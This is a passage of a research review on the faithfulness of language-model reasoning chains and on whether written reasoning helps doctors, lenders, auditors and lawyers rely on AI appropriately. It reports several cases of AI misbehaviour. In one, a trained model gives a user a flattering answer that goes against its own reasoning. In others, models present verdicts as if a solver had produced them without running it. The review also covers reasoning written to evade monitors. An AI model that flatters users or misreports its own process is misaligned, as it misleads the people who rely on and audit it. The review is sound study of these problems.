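Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied what happens to people whose requests fail for several such reasons at once. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified it. Gemma-4-12B gave the excess assets as the reason. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

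Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Software decided the cases by applying seven sets of rules for public benefits, student aid and access to computer systems, and the language models only explained the results. None of the cases involved credit. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the refusal without changing what the person had asked for.

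In six of the seven sets of rules, giving one correct reason was almost never enough when several applied. The strongest commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of refusals that involved several reasons, while open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' pass rate averaged 84%.

Checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Among explanations that fully covered at least one real reason, 37% would still have left the person refused. When GPT-6 Luna was asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, its answers poorly predicted which explanations would work, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.97 when it was asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed.

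Asking for every reason behind a refusal raised the pass rates of all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts that had nothing to do with the refusal.

An explanation can pass this test without giving good advice, because it only has to cite the right facts and might not tell the person what to change them to. When Arunkumar had 13 models write to the applicant and then made exactly the changes they proposed, the request succeeded only 8% to 56% of the time.

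Credit applicants could have the same problem. Suppose the lender in the loan case also required two years in the same job, and the applicant had only one. A chain that ended with the finding that payments were 47.5% of income would give a true and sufficient reason for refusal. But the applicant might pay off a debt, reapply and be refused again for having too little time in the job. The lender should therefore also test whether an applicant who fixed every problem listed in the notice would get the loan.

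### Auditing

Research on auditing has concentrated on whether models can perform audit tasks. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models across academic fields, describes a benchmark called AuditBench that tests whether models can find errors in financial statements and cite the relevant standards. It also describes "co-piloted auditing", in which an auditor uses step-by-step prompts to have ChatGPT examine accounting entries, calculate ratios and look for anomalies.

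*Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if companies' reports met accounting requirements. No single prompt worked best for every model, and the researchers were "not confident" that unmodified models could do the job reliably. They also warned that false alarms can be costly in an audit. The models tested included Llama 2, released in 2023, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

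None of this work tests faithfulness. A model that cites the right accounting standard might have reached the same conclusion under a different one, as many models did when researchers swapped the articles in human rights cases. No published experiment seems to alter the evidence in an audit file and check whether the model's reasons and conclusion both change.

Such an experiment would not be hard to design. In the earlier example, where a model matched 200 invoices to bank receipts, a tester could reduce the amounts on 20 of the receipts and run the model again. The new chain should mention the shortfall. An experienced auditor would have to decide beforehand how large a shortfall should change the conclusion, because a few missing dollars should not.

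The tester could also add a letter from a customer who disputes a large invoice. Under audit documentation standards, a reasoning chain that did not address the letter would be a problem even if the revenue figure were correct.

Hint tests would be especially useful for estimates, such as how much a company should set aside for customers who may never pay. The tester could give the model the same file with and without a note that management considers its current estimate adequate. If the note often changed the model's conclusion but was missing from the chain, an auditor reading the chain would not know that the model had relied on management's opinion of its own accounts.

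## Do reasoning chains help people decide when to rely on an AI?

An unfaithful reasoning chain could still be useful if it helped readers tell good advice from bad. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI's answer with or without its reasons and comparing their decisions. In most of these experiments, reasons made people more willing to accept the answer, including when it was wrong. Reasons helped people reject wrong answers mainly when people could check the reasoning against material they had at hand.

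### What counts as appropriate reliance

People rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Average accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose a loan officer working alone decides 70 of 100 applications correctly, and a model decides 80 correctly. If the officer copied all of the model's decisions, the officer's accuracy would rise by ten points, but the officer would catch none of the model's 20 errors.

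Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separately measured how well physicians accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. They gave 46 physicians 16 written dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages it cited from medical texts, and could change their answers. When the physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Perfectly appropriate reliance would mean 100% on both measures.

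This definition depends on whether the advice is correct, regardless of what produced it. Under it, a credit officer who accepts the refusal in the postcode example relies on the model appropriately, because the lender's policy does call for a refusal. Experiments on readers therefore can't replace tests of faithfulness.

### Why reported trust is poor evidence

People can become more confident in an AI's answers without getting better at judging them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

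People also tend to trust a system more when they agree with its verdict. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 online workers each read one reasoning chain about whether behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Trust in the system and agreement with its verdict had a correlation of 0.82. People who reported more trust were also less likely to say that the chain contained an error. This is partly reasonable, since noticing an error is a good reason to trust a system less. But we can't tell from a high trust rating whether a reader checked the chain and found nothing wrong, or liked the verdict and didn't check.

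### Trials with doctors

Doubts about explanations predate reasoning models. Cohen and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI often do no better than the stronger of the two would alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. The trial left open whether written reasoning would protect doctors better.

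Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI. The other three received GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a step-by-step reasoning chain. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients, each from one or two images and a description of about 55 words.

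Radiologists who saw the reasoning chain were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the chain helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the chain, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time with the short answer, depending on whether the few sentences that came with it were correct. The chain seems to have helped by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, which they followed 90.8% to 94.0% of the time with the chain and 81.2% to 90.1% of the time with the short answer. They followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the chain contained mistakes as when it didn't, so they may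 have judged the diagnosis more than the steps.

The model also got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote a chain, instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its output was equally accurate in every format, the chain had no significant advantage. They argue that this comparison drops the cases in which the AI's help mattered most, and the chain still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors. But at least part of the benefit probably came from the model's better diagnoses, which the radiologists could have had without reading the reasoning.

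Good reasoning can also lead people to accept a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases. When the model's reasons were of higher quality, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions, but their odds of accepting an incorrect one were 71% higher. In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumor for a synovial sarcoma. It gave a persuasive account of the scan, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

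### Does quoted evidence help?

The passages that Chanda and colleagues showed their physicians made the AI's answers traceable. Each physician judged whether each passage supported the answer, and these judgments went with large differences in behavior:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
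| Physician right, AI wrong: physician held firm | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians were usually right to follow answers that seemed well supported. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a passage supported the AI's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The danger came from passages that were about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer, because a physician who opened the source would find a real text on the right subject and could miss the problem.

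The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the study did not randomize the quality of the passages. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so some may have rated them as supportive because they already found the answer convincing. No group saw the answer without passages.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) included such a comparison in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, with 308 US adults and yes-or-no style questions about general facts. They varied whether an AI's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. Half of the answers were wrong.

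| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

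Sources helped laypeople in this experiment, but apparent support from sources misled physicians in the other. The laypeople could open web pages that were usually accurate and often contained the answer to a simple question. The physicians had the much harder task of deciding whether a passage about a disease justified a particular diagnosis or treatment.

### When a reader can find the error

The best result for written reasoning comes from Cohen and colleagues, who used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They assigned 80 people to four groups and gave each person ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right. People who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, which was better than the AI's 60%.

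The explanation helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. They agreed with its right answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%, and replaced its wrong answers with the correct one 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues, helped less on both measures. Each group had only 20 people, and even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

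The same approach failed in a second experiment, which used visual puzzles and had 100 participants. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers. This was the lowest rate of any group that had AI help, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, while a written account of shapes and patterns is harder to compare with the picture. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The four-step loan refusal is closer to the LSAT, since a reader can check it against the figures and policy in the file. A recommendation to operate is harder to check, like the puzzles, because it depends on how a model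 weighed the findings.

Separate steps can make an error easy to find. In one of Kim and colleagues' questions, the AI's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see that the answer was wrong. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction like this than when there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random.

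Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. Park and colleagues planted one kind of error in each of their flawed chains. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but only 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains, so some of the 39.4% were probably guesses. Phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone.

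Park and colleagues' readers could see the picture and the scenario, and the researchers asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error. A credit officer reading the reasoning chain for the loan, which omits the postcode, would not be prompted to look for one.

### What the reader knows and the model doesn't

A loan officer who has met the applicant, or a doctor who has noticed something that isn't in the record, may know something an AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning. They had 752 people play hiring managers and paid them for each correct decision. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both saw a candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a rating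 for personality, the most important of the three, and knew that the AI couldn't see it.

In these later rounds, people agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its recommendation, 81.3% when they also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

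Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge. The higher agreement supports this conclusion, but the smaller improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds and left them less room to improve. The effect is also modest, and hiring from three ratings is much simpler than judging a real application.

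### Experts and laypeople

Expertise protects people from some bad advice. Song and colleagues found that more expert readers had 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning chain would have helped either group.

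But experts can also reject good advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, with advice from GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time. The tutors overrode correct advice more often, so they were right in 71.2% of cases overall, compared with 74.7% for the laypeople. The tutors were experts only in a loose sense, since their average age was 22.

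Written reasons raised the rate at which the tutors followed wrong advice from 66.0% to 75.0%, and the rate for laypeople from 75.5% to 79.7%. The reasons also slowed the tutors from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds per case and the laypeople from 6.9 to 11.9. Neither group became significantly more accurate. When the relevant words in the tutor's message were highlighted instead, people took about as long but did not follow wrong advice significantly more often.

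Ratings by physicians and laypeople in Afolabi and colleagues' study suggested that the two groups may also notice different faults. A layperson can catch two contradictory figures, but it takes a specialist to see that a passage about the right disease doesn't support the proposed treatment.

### Chains, summaries and lists

Shortening a reasoning chain doesn't seem to make readers more careful. In Chen, Gao and Liang's study, people agreed with the AI about as often when they saw only the first of three lines of reasoning as when they saw all three. The extra reasoning also didn't help them find mistakes.

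*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that people found DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning chains more demanding and frustrating than summaries of them or explanations written afterwards. These ratings don't show whether summaries help people decide when to rely on an AI, and a text that is easier to read could also make a wrong answer more convincing. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026), earlier research found that highlighted chains can help people recognize right answers but also make wrong ones more persuasive.

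Offering several answers may be no safer than arguing for one. The radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were the worst at resisting the model's errors. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they chose it 63.3% to 80.0% of the time, even though the right one was further down in three of those seven cases. The model made its mistakes on different patients in each format, so harder cases may explain some of the gap. A ranked list also differs from an argument for both sides, because readers can see which answer the model ranked first.

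Qian and colleagues want models to state a conclusion and then defend it. They expect this structure to help reviewers find errors even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test it with human readers, and the results from radiology and dermatology give reason to doubt that it would help.

Another option is to make readers stop and think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts that push people to examine an AI's plan for a writing task. People given the "Assumptions" prompt missed the fewest errors, and those given the "WhatIf" prompt missed the most. This was the only significant difference between the groups, so the choice of prompt may matter more than having one.

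### Short cases and real work

All the experiments above used written cases, stored images, puzzles or simulated decisions. Their participants were doctors, tutors and laypeople, so applying the results to lawyers, loan officers or auditors takes some guesswork. In several experiments, the researchers also chose how often the AI was wrong. Someone who uses a model that errs once in a hundred cases would probably check its answers less than a participant who has just seen an AI fail.

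Doctors at work are also under more time pressure than study participants. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip the reasoning and read only the recommendation.

Evidence from practice is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial in working clinics, where some physicians received an AI system's reports before seeing patients. Software that tried to distinguish these physicians' clinical notes from those of other physicians did little better than chance. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't copying the AI. But the notes would also have been similar if physicians had agreed with the reports or ignored them, and the comparison doesn't show what happened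 when a report was wrong.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by laypeople who had used AI advice in their own legal disputes. They relied on the advice because it read like a lawyer's work and had a reassuring tone. Other Reddit users often pointed out the errors and challenged the overconfident advice. The study covers only people who chose to post and has no comparison group.

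## What makes a decision depend on its written steps?

Changing a written step is most likely to change the decision when the model can't solve the problem without writing, or when separate software calculates the decision from what the model wrote. An ordinary loan refusal or an exam-style diagnosis probably fits neither case.

### Several routes to one answer

A model's layers run many calculations in parallel, and several can lead to the same answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. In the loan case, a model could refuse the loan because of the 40% cap, a general impression of risk, or the postcode, and write the same four steps each time.

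Some reasoning chains are too flawed to have produced the answers that follow them. Barez and colleagues describe work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models solving competition mathematics problems sometimes made nonsensical leaps but still gave the correct solution. The models either used a better method than the one they wrote down or remembered the answer.

Memory can also affect legal answers. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in SARA, a public collection of short US tax cases. They mixed original cases with reworded versions and asked models to pick out the originals. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and GPT-4.1 at least 30.8%.

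Recognizing a case doesn't prove that a model remembers its answer, so the researchers also changed the figures in the cases and the tax rules. On yes-or-no questions that needed calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 75% and GPT-5's from 98% to 73%. The new questions may have been harder, since the amounts in their false statements were only 1% to 5% off. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had recognized few of the original cases, did no worse on the changed ones, so memory probably explains part of the drop.

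A model that has memorized how much tax is due can still write out a textbook calculation that ends at that figure. Its training data won't include a real client's case, but it probably includes last year's tax thresholds.

### When the answer settles

A model commits early when its answer settles internally before the written reasoning ends. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that early commitment depends heavily on how hard the question is. They gave DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b two sets of multiple-choice questions, one that mostly tests recall and one of graduate-level science problems. At each point in a chain, they compared what a probe could predict from the model's internal numbers with what another model could tell from the text so far.

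On the recall questions, the probe could usually predict the final answer near the start, long before a reader of the text could. On the science questions, the reader's predictions of DeepSeek-R1's answers improved about as fast as the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates of improvement averaged 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader's predictions improved more slowly than the probe's even on the hard science questions. Among DeepSeek models of different sizes, the larger models' answers tended to become predictable sooner.

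The gap shows that the text disclosed the answer late. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative", which suggests pretense, but a model that lists several considerations before stating its conclusion would also show a gap, because the reader has to wait for the text to point to an answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off three open models' reasoning chains after each sentence and made the models answer. With gpt-oss-20b, confidence in the final answer usually jumped in a single sentence. Depending on the set of questions, this happened 43% to 68% of the way through its chains, compared with 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. They conclude that a model's family matters more than the question's difficulty.

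The apparent conflict with Boppana and colleagues may arise because the two studies selected different chains. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that the model could answer correctly without a chain, which probably removed many of the easy questions on which early commitment is most common.

They also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition mathematics problems. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the jump in confidence, the model kept its answer 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they corrupted the same share after the jump. With half of the numbers corrupted, the figures were 27% and 72%. The answer was therefore much more likely to depend on the steps before the jump than on those after it.

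The text after the jump often contained hedging and rechecking. In a loan file, "let me check the credit report again" might reassure an auditor but may come too late to affect the decision. But such remarks aren't always empty. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though not reliably at the moment of the shift.

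A model can also be able to give the right answer early without having settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes tests on written arithmetic in which an answer counted as settled only if the model got it right from some point in the chain onward. Models could often answer correctly from the question alone, but then gave wrong answers partway through the chain and settled on the right one only near the end.

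Other experiments show that an internal answer can affect the final one. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), researchers removed the signal for the answer from a model's internal numbers. In one 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was right in up to 55% of cases on one set of questions. The effect was smaller elsewhere, reaching 23% for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

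Committing early to an answer does the most harm when the answer is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of these mistakes, the model favored the wrong option by the midpoint of its chain and kept favoring it to the end. If a similar model misread a scan this way, the second half of its chain would give a doctor more reasons to believe the mistake.

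### When the model has to write

The best argument for trusting chains is that some problems are too hard to solve without them. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before producing each token. In a longer calculation, it has to pass intermediate results through the written text. If the model needs those results, changing them should change the answer. The title of a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues makes a related claim, "When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors" (cited in Hase and Potts, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026).

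The number-changing experiment by Scalena and colleagues supports this argument because it used only problems on which the chain had helped. But the argument covers only the steps that the model needs. A chain can contain an essential calculation followed by a justification that the model didn't need. An undisclosed factor can also influence an essential step, as when a postcode affects how a model reads an unclear payslip.

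Whether a task requires written steps also depends on the model. A larger model may be able to solve a problem within its layers that a smaller one has to work through in writing. GPT-6 Astra repeats part of its network before producing text, and designs like this may extend what a model can do without written steps.

The tax cases give some idea of which professional tasks need written steps. In the table below, o1 and GPT-5 are reasoning models and the other three are not.

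| Model | Questions about legal concepts, % right | Amount of tax owed, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 42 |
| o1 | 90 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 90 | 80 |

The reasoning models were only slightly better at deciding whether a concept applied, such as whether someone counted as a dependent, but far better at calculating tax. Guessing partly explains the contrast, since it gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no tax amounts. The models also differ in other ways. Still, calculating tax plausibly depends more on writing out the steps, since each figure depends on the one before.

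Other legal tasks look more like the conceptual questions. When Jiang and Yang asked GPT-3 to name the crime in Chinese cases, it did better without written reasoning than when told to think step by step. Most of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested on medical exams also gained little or nothing from a reasoning chain. A diagnosis from a few classic symptoms may need only recall. Calculating a drug dose that depends on weight, kidney function and several earlier results is more likely to require written steps.

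In finance, calculating compound interest over many periods, as in the FinChain problems, probably also depends on written steps. For the loan refusal, a large model could probably add $1,400 to $500 and compare the total with 40% of $4,000 without writing anything. Deciding whether to operate or whether a borrower seems reliable may not need written steps either, because weighing several considerations isn't a long series of calculations.

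A lender can investigate whether a model's decisions depend on its written steps by asking for decisions with and without a reasoning chain. If accuracy is the same, the model doesn't need the chain. If accuracy falls without the chain, writing the steps helps, but the lender still has to edit them to find out which ones matter. The comparison requires a model whose reasoning the lender can switch off, which rules out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

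### Training models to respond to decisive facts

Developers can also try to train models to give reasons that match their decisions. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method called Juris Policy Optimization to train small models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. Each reasoning chain has to cover the facts, the relevant articles of the law, the charge and the sentence, in that order. A larger model, given the court's judgment, wrote example chains for the small models to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small models mostly for correct predictions, and less for including all four steps at sufficient length and making them fit together.

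To test this training, the researchers' legal collaborators edited one decisive fact, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. A 7-billion-parameter model changed its article, charge or sentence as the law required in 43% of cases before the training, 61% after imitating the examples, and 83% after the full method.

This result shows that the predictions respond to the right facts, which is valuable in itself. Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that the chains drive the predictions, but as in the test of 200 loan files, a model that ignored its own chain could do just as well.

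Their comparison of two kinds of example chain is more suggestive. When the larger model wrote its examples by working backwards from the judgment, the final model responded correctly to only 60% of the edits, instead of 83%. Everything else in the training was the same, so the order of reasoning in the examples affected how well the model learned to use the facts.

A complete chain can still mislead. In one sample case, a man pushed a neighbor during a dispute over drainage pipes, and the neighbor fell and broke a leg. The model's chain contains all four steps and the right article and charge. The model then proposes a lighter sentence of 10 months because the man had surrendered and confessed. The facts printed with the case include neither a surrender nor a confession, so the model may have invented its reason for leniency.

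Part of the reward depends only on whether each step is present and long enough, and rewarding chains for their appearance can make them less informative. The reward for consistency is highest when the prison term is typical for the charge, which could discourage a model from recommending an unusual sentence in an unusual case.

### Training chains to reveal what changed the answer

Hase and Potts reward chains for helping a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. With hints, their method works like this:

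1. The researchers add a hint to a question, as in other hint tests.
2. The model answers the question with the hint, writing a chain, and answers it again without the hint.
3. A second model reads the first chain and predicts the answer without the hint.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to describe the hint's influence, with up to ten attempts.
5. Training makes chains that lead to correct predictions more likely and the others less likely.

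The second model at first detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Training also worked much better than asking for faithful reasoning. A smaller model trained on general-knowledge questions also became better at disclosing hints in medical exam questions.

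The trained model still follows hints. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's donut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that eating the donut was unacceptable, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answers that it was fine. If the same training worked for postcodes, the lender's model would still use them, but the lender could find this out by reading the chain.

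The method helped much less when the second question differed in a more general way, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The second model's predictions improved by about two percentage points in these cases. On law questions, even this improvement came from answers that were easier to predict, and the chains were no more helpful.

Training also worked less well for hints against an answer. On a measure that combines detected hints and false alarms, it raised a large Qwen model's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Every question had two options, so a hint against one was also a hint for the other. This suggests that the model learned to disclose familiar kinds of hint rather than whatever had influenced it. A lender would need to train the model on the factors it worried about and still test for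 others.

### Letting a solver decide

In another approach, the model translates a case into facts and rules, and a separate program called a solver computes the result from them. Lyu and colleagues developed this approach to faithful chains in 2023. The idea of running law as a program is much older, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues cite a 1986 paper on doing this with the British Nationality Act.

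The loan decision could work like this:

1. The model reads the file and fills in three figures: income of $4,000, existing payments of $1,400 and a new payment of $500.
2. A programmer has already written the lender's policy as a rule to refuse the loan if total payments exceed 40% of income.
3. The solver adds the payments, divides by income and gets 47.5%.
4. The solver returns a refusal, and the lender's software records it as the decision.

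The decision depends on the three figures by design. Changing the existing payments to $400 would lead to an approval, whatever decision the model would have produced on its own. The solver never receives the postcode.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested this arrangement on the tax cases, using hand-coded rules. GPT-4o calculated the right tax 10% of the time alone and 82% of the time with a solver. GPT-5.1 was already right 82% of the time without a solver and gained only one percentage point with it. When the researchers changed the figures in the cases and rules, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the yes-or-no calculation questions fell to 75% alone but stayed at 98% with a solver. But o4-mini's accuracy on tax calculations fell from 85% to 70% even with a solver, which suggests that it translated the altered cases less reliably.

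Models did better on the conceptual questions without the solver. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was right 92% of the time alone and 80% of the time with the solver. Fixed categories may leave out details that matter when deciding whether someone is a dependent.

A solver also makes it easier for a system to decline to answer. In earlier work by Jurayj and colleagues, which Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarize, GPT-5 alone got 76% of tax bills right and 24% wrong. With a solver, hand-coded rules and checks on the program, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. A firm with an accountant available for the unanswered cases might reasonably prefer the second setup.

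### What can go wrong in the translation

Most contracts don't come with hand-coded rules. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into formal logic, along with a claim about each clause. A solver then checked whether the clause could be true while the claim was false. If not, the claim followed from the clause. If the clause and the claim couldn't both be true, they contradicted each other. Otherwise, the solver returned "neutral".

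A lawyer would often infer more from a clause than strict logic allows. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Under strict logic, the clause is neutral on whether the recipient may use the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, because it doesn't establish that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure.

The researchers compared the solver's results with the models' own answers, both directly from the text and from the formal translation:

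| Model | From the text, % right | From the translation, % right | Solver, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%, so the solver didn't really help three of the five models. Even after three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's translations and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were unusable, though none of Claude's were. Other translations contained assumptions that the models had made up, and a solver treats these as true. For example, one clause required a party to return materials on request, and the translation added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause didn't mention.

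The answers in the middle column are more accurate but could mislead an auditor. The prompt told the models to get their answers by running the solver, but they gave answers in the same form without running it. In 15.3% of cases, gpt-oss-120b reported a definite result where the real solver found the clause neutral. Qwen's figure was 52.5% including cases where the solver couldn't use its translation, and 28.6% without them. Someone reading formal logic followed by a verdict would assume that a program had derived the verdict from the logic, but a log of the system's actions would show that no program had run.

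Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn a neutral result into a definite one. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept those assumptions. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose, which is a much narrower task than reviewing the whole chain.

### When someone corrects the checklist

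Many systems use a simpler design, in which the model fills in a checklist and then draws the conclusion itself. A doctor who corrects an item on the checklist would expect the recommendation to change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested 12 open models on four tasks in which the checklist, or a similar structure, fully determines the answer. In one task, the model marks which points a chemistry student's answer has earned, and the grade is the sum of those points. The researchers edited the structure and asked the models for the answer again.

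Models often failed to follow edits to their written steps. On a fact-checking task, their verdicts agreed with their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but agreed both before and after the edit only 49% of the time. On three of the four tasks, the average drop was between 18 and 23 percentage points. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it, so a doctor who corrects a mistaken step may not change the model's decision.

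The largest drop came when Qwen3-235B had to trace a short computer program step by step and give its output. Its answers matched its own traces 74% of the time, but only 16% matched both before and after the trace was edited. The model could still see the program, so it may have noticed that the edited trace was wrong and calculated the real output, as a good programmer might. But with two smaller models, instructions to prioritize the edited structure helped only a little and sometimes made things worse, so a reviewer can't count on a prompt to solve the problem.

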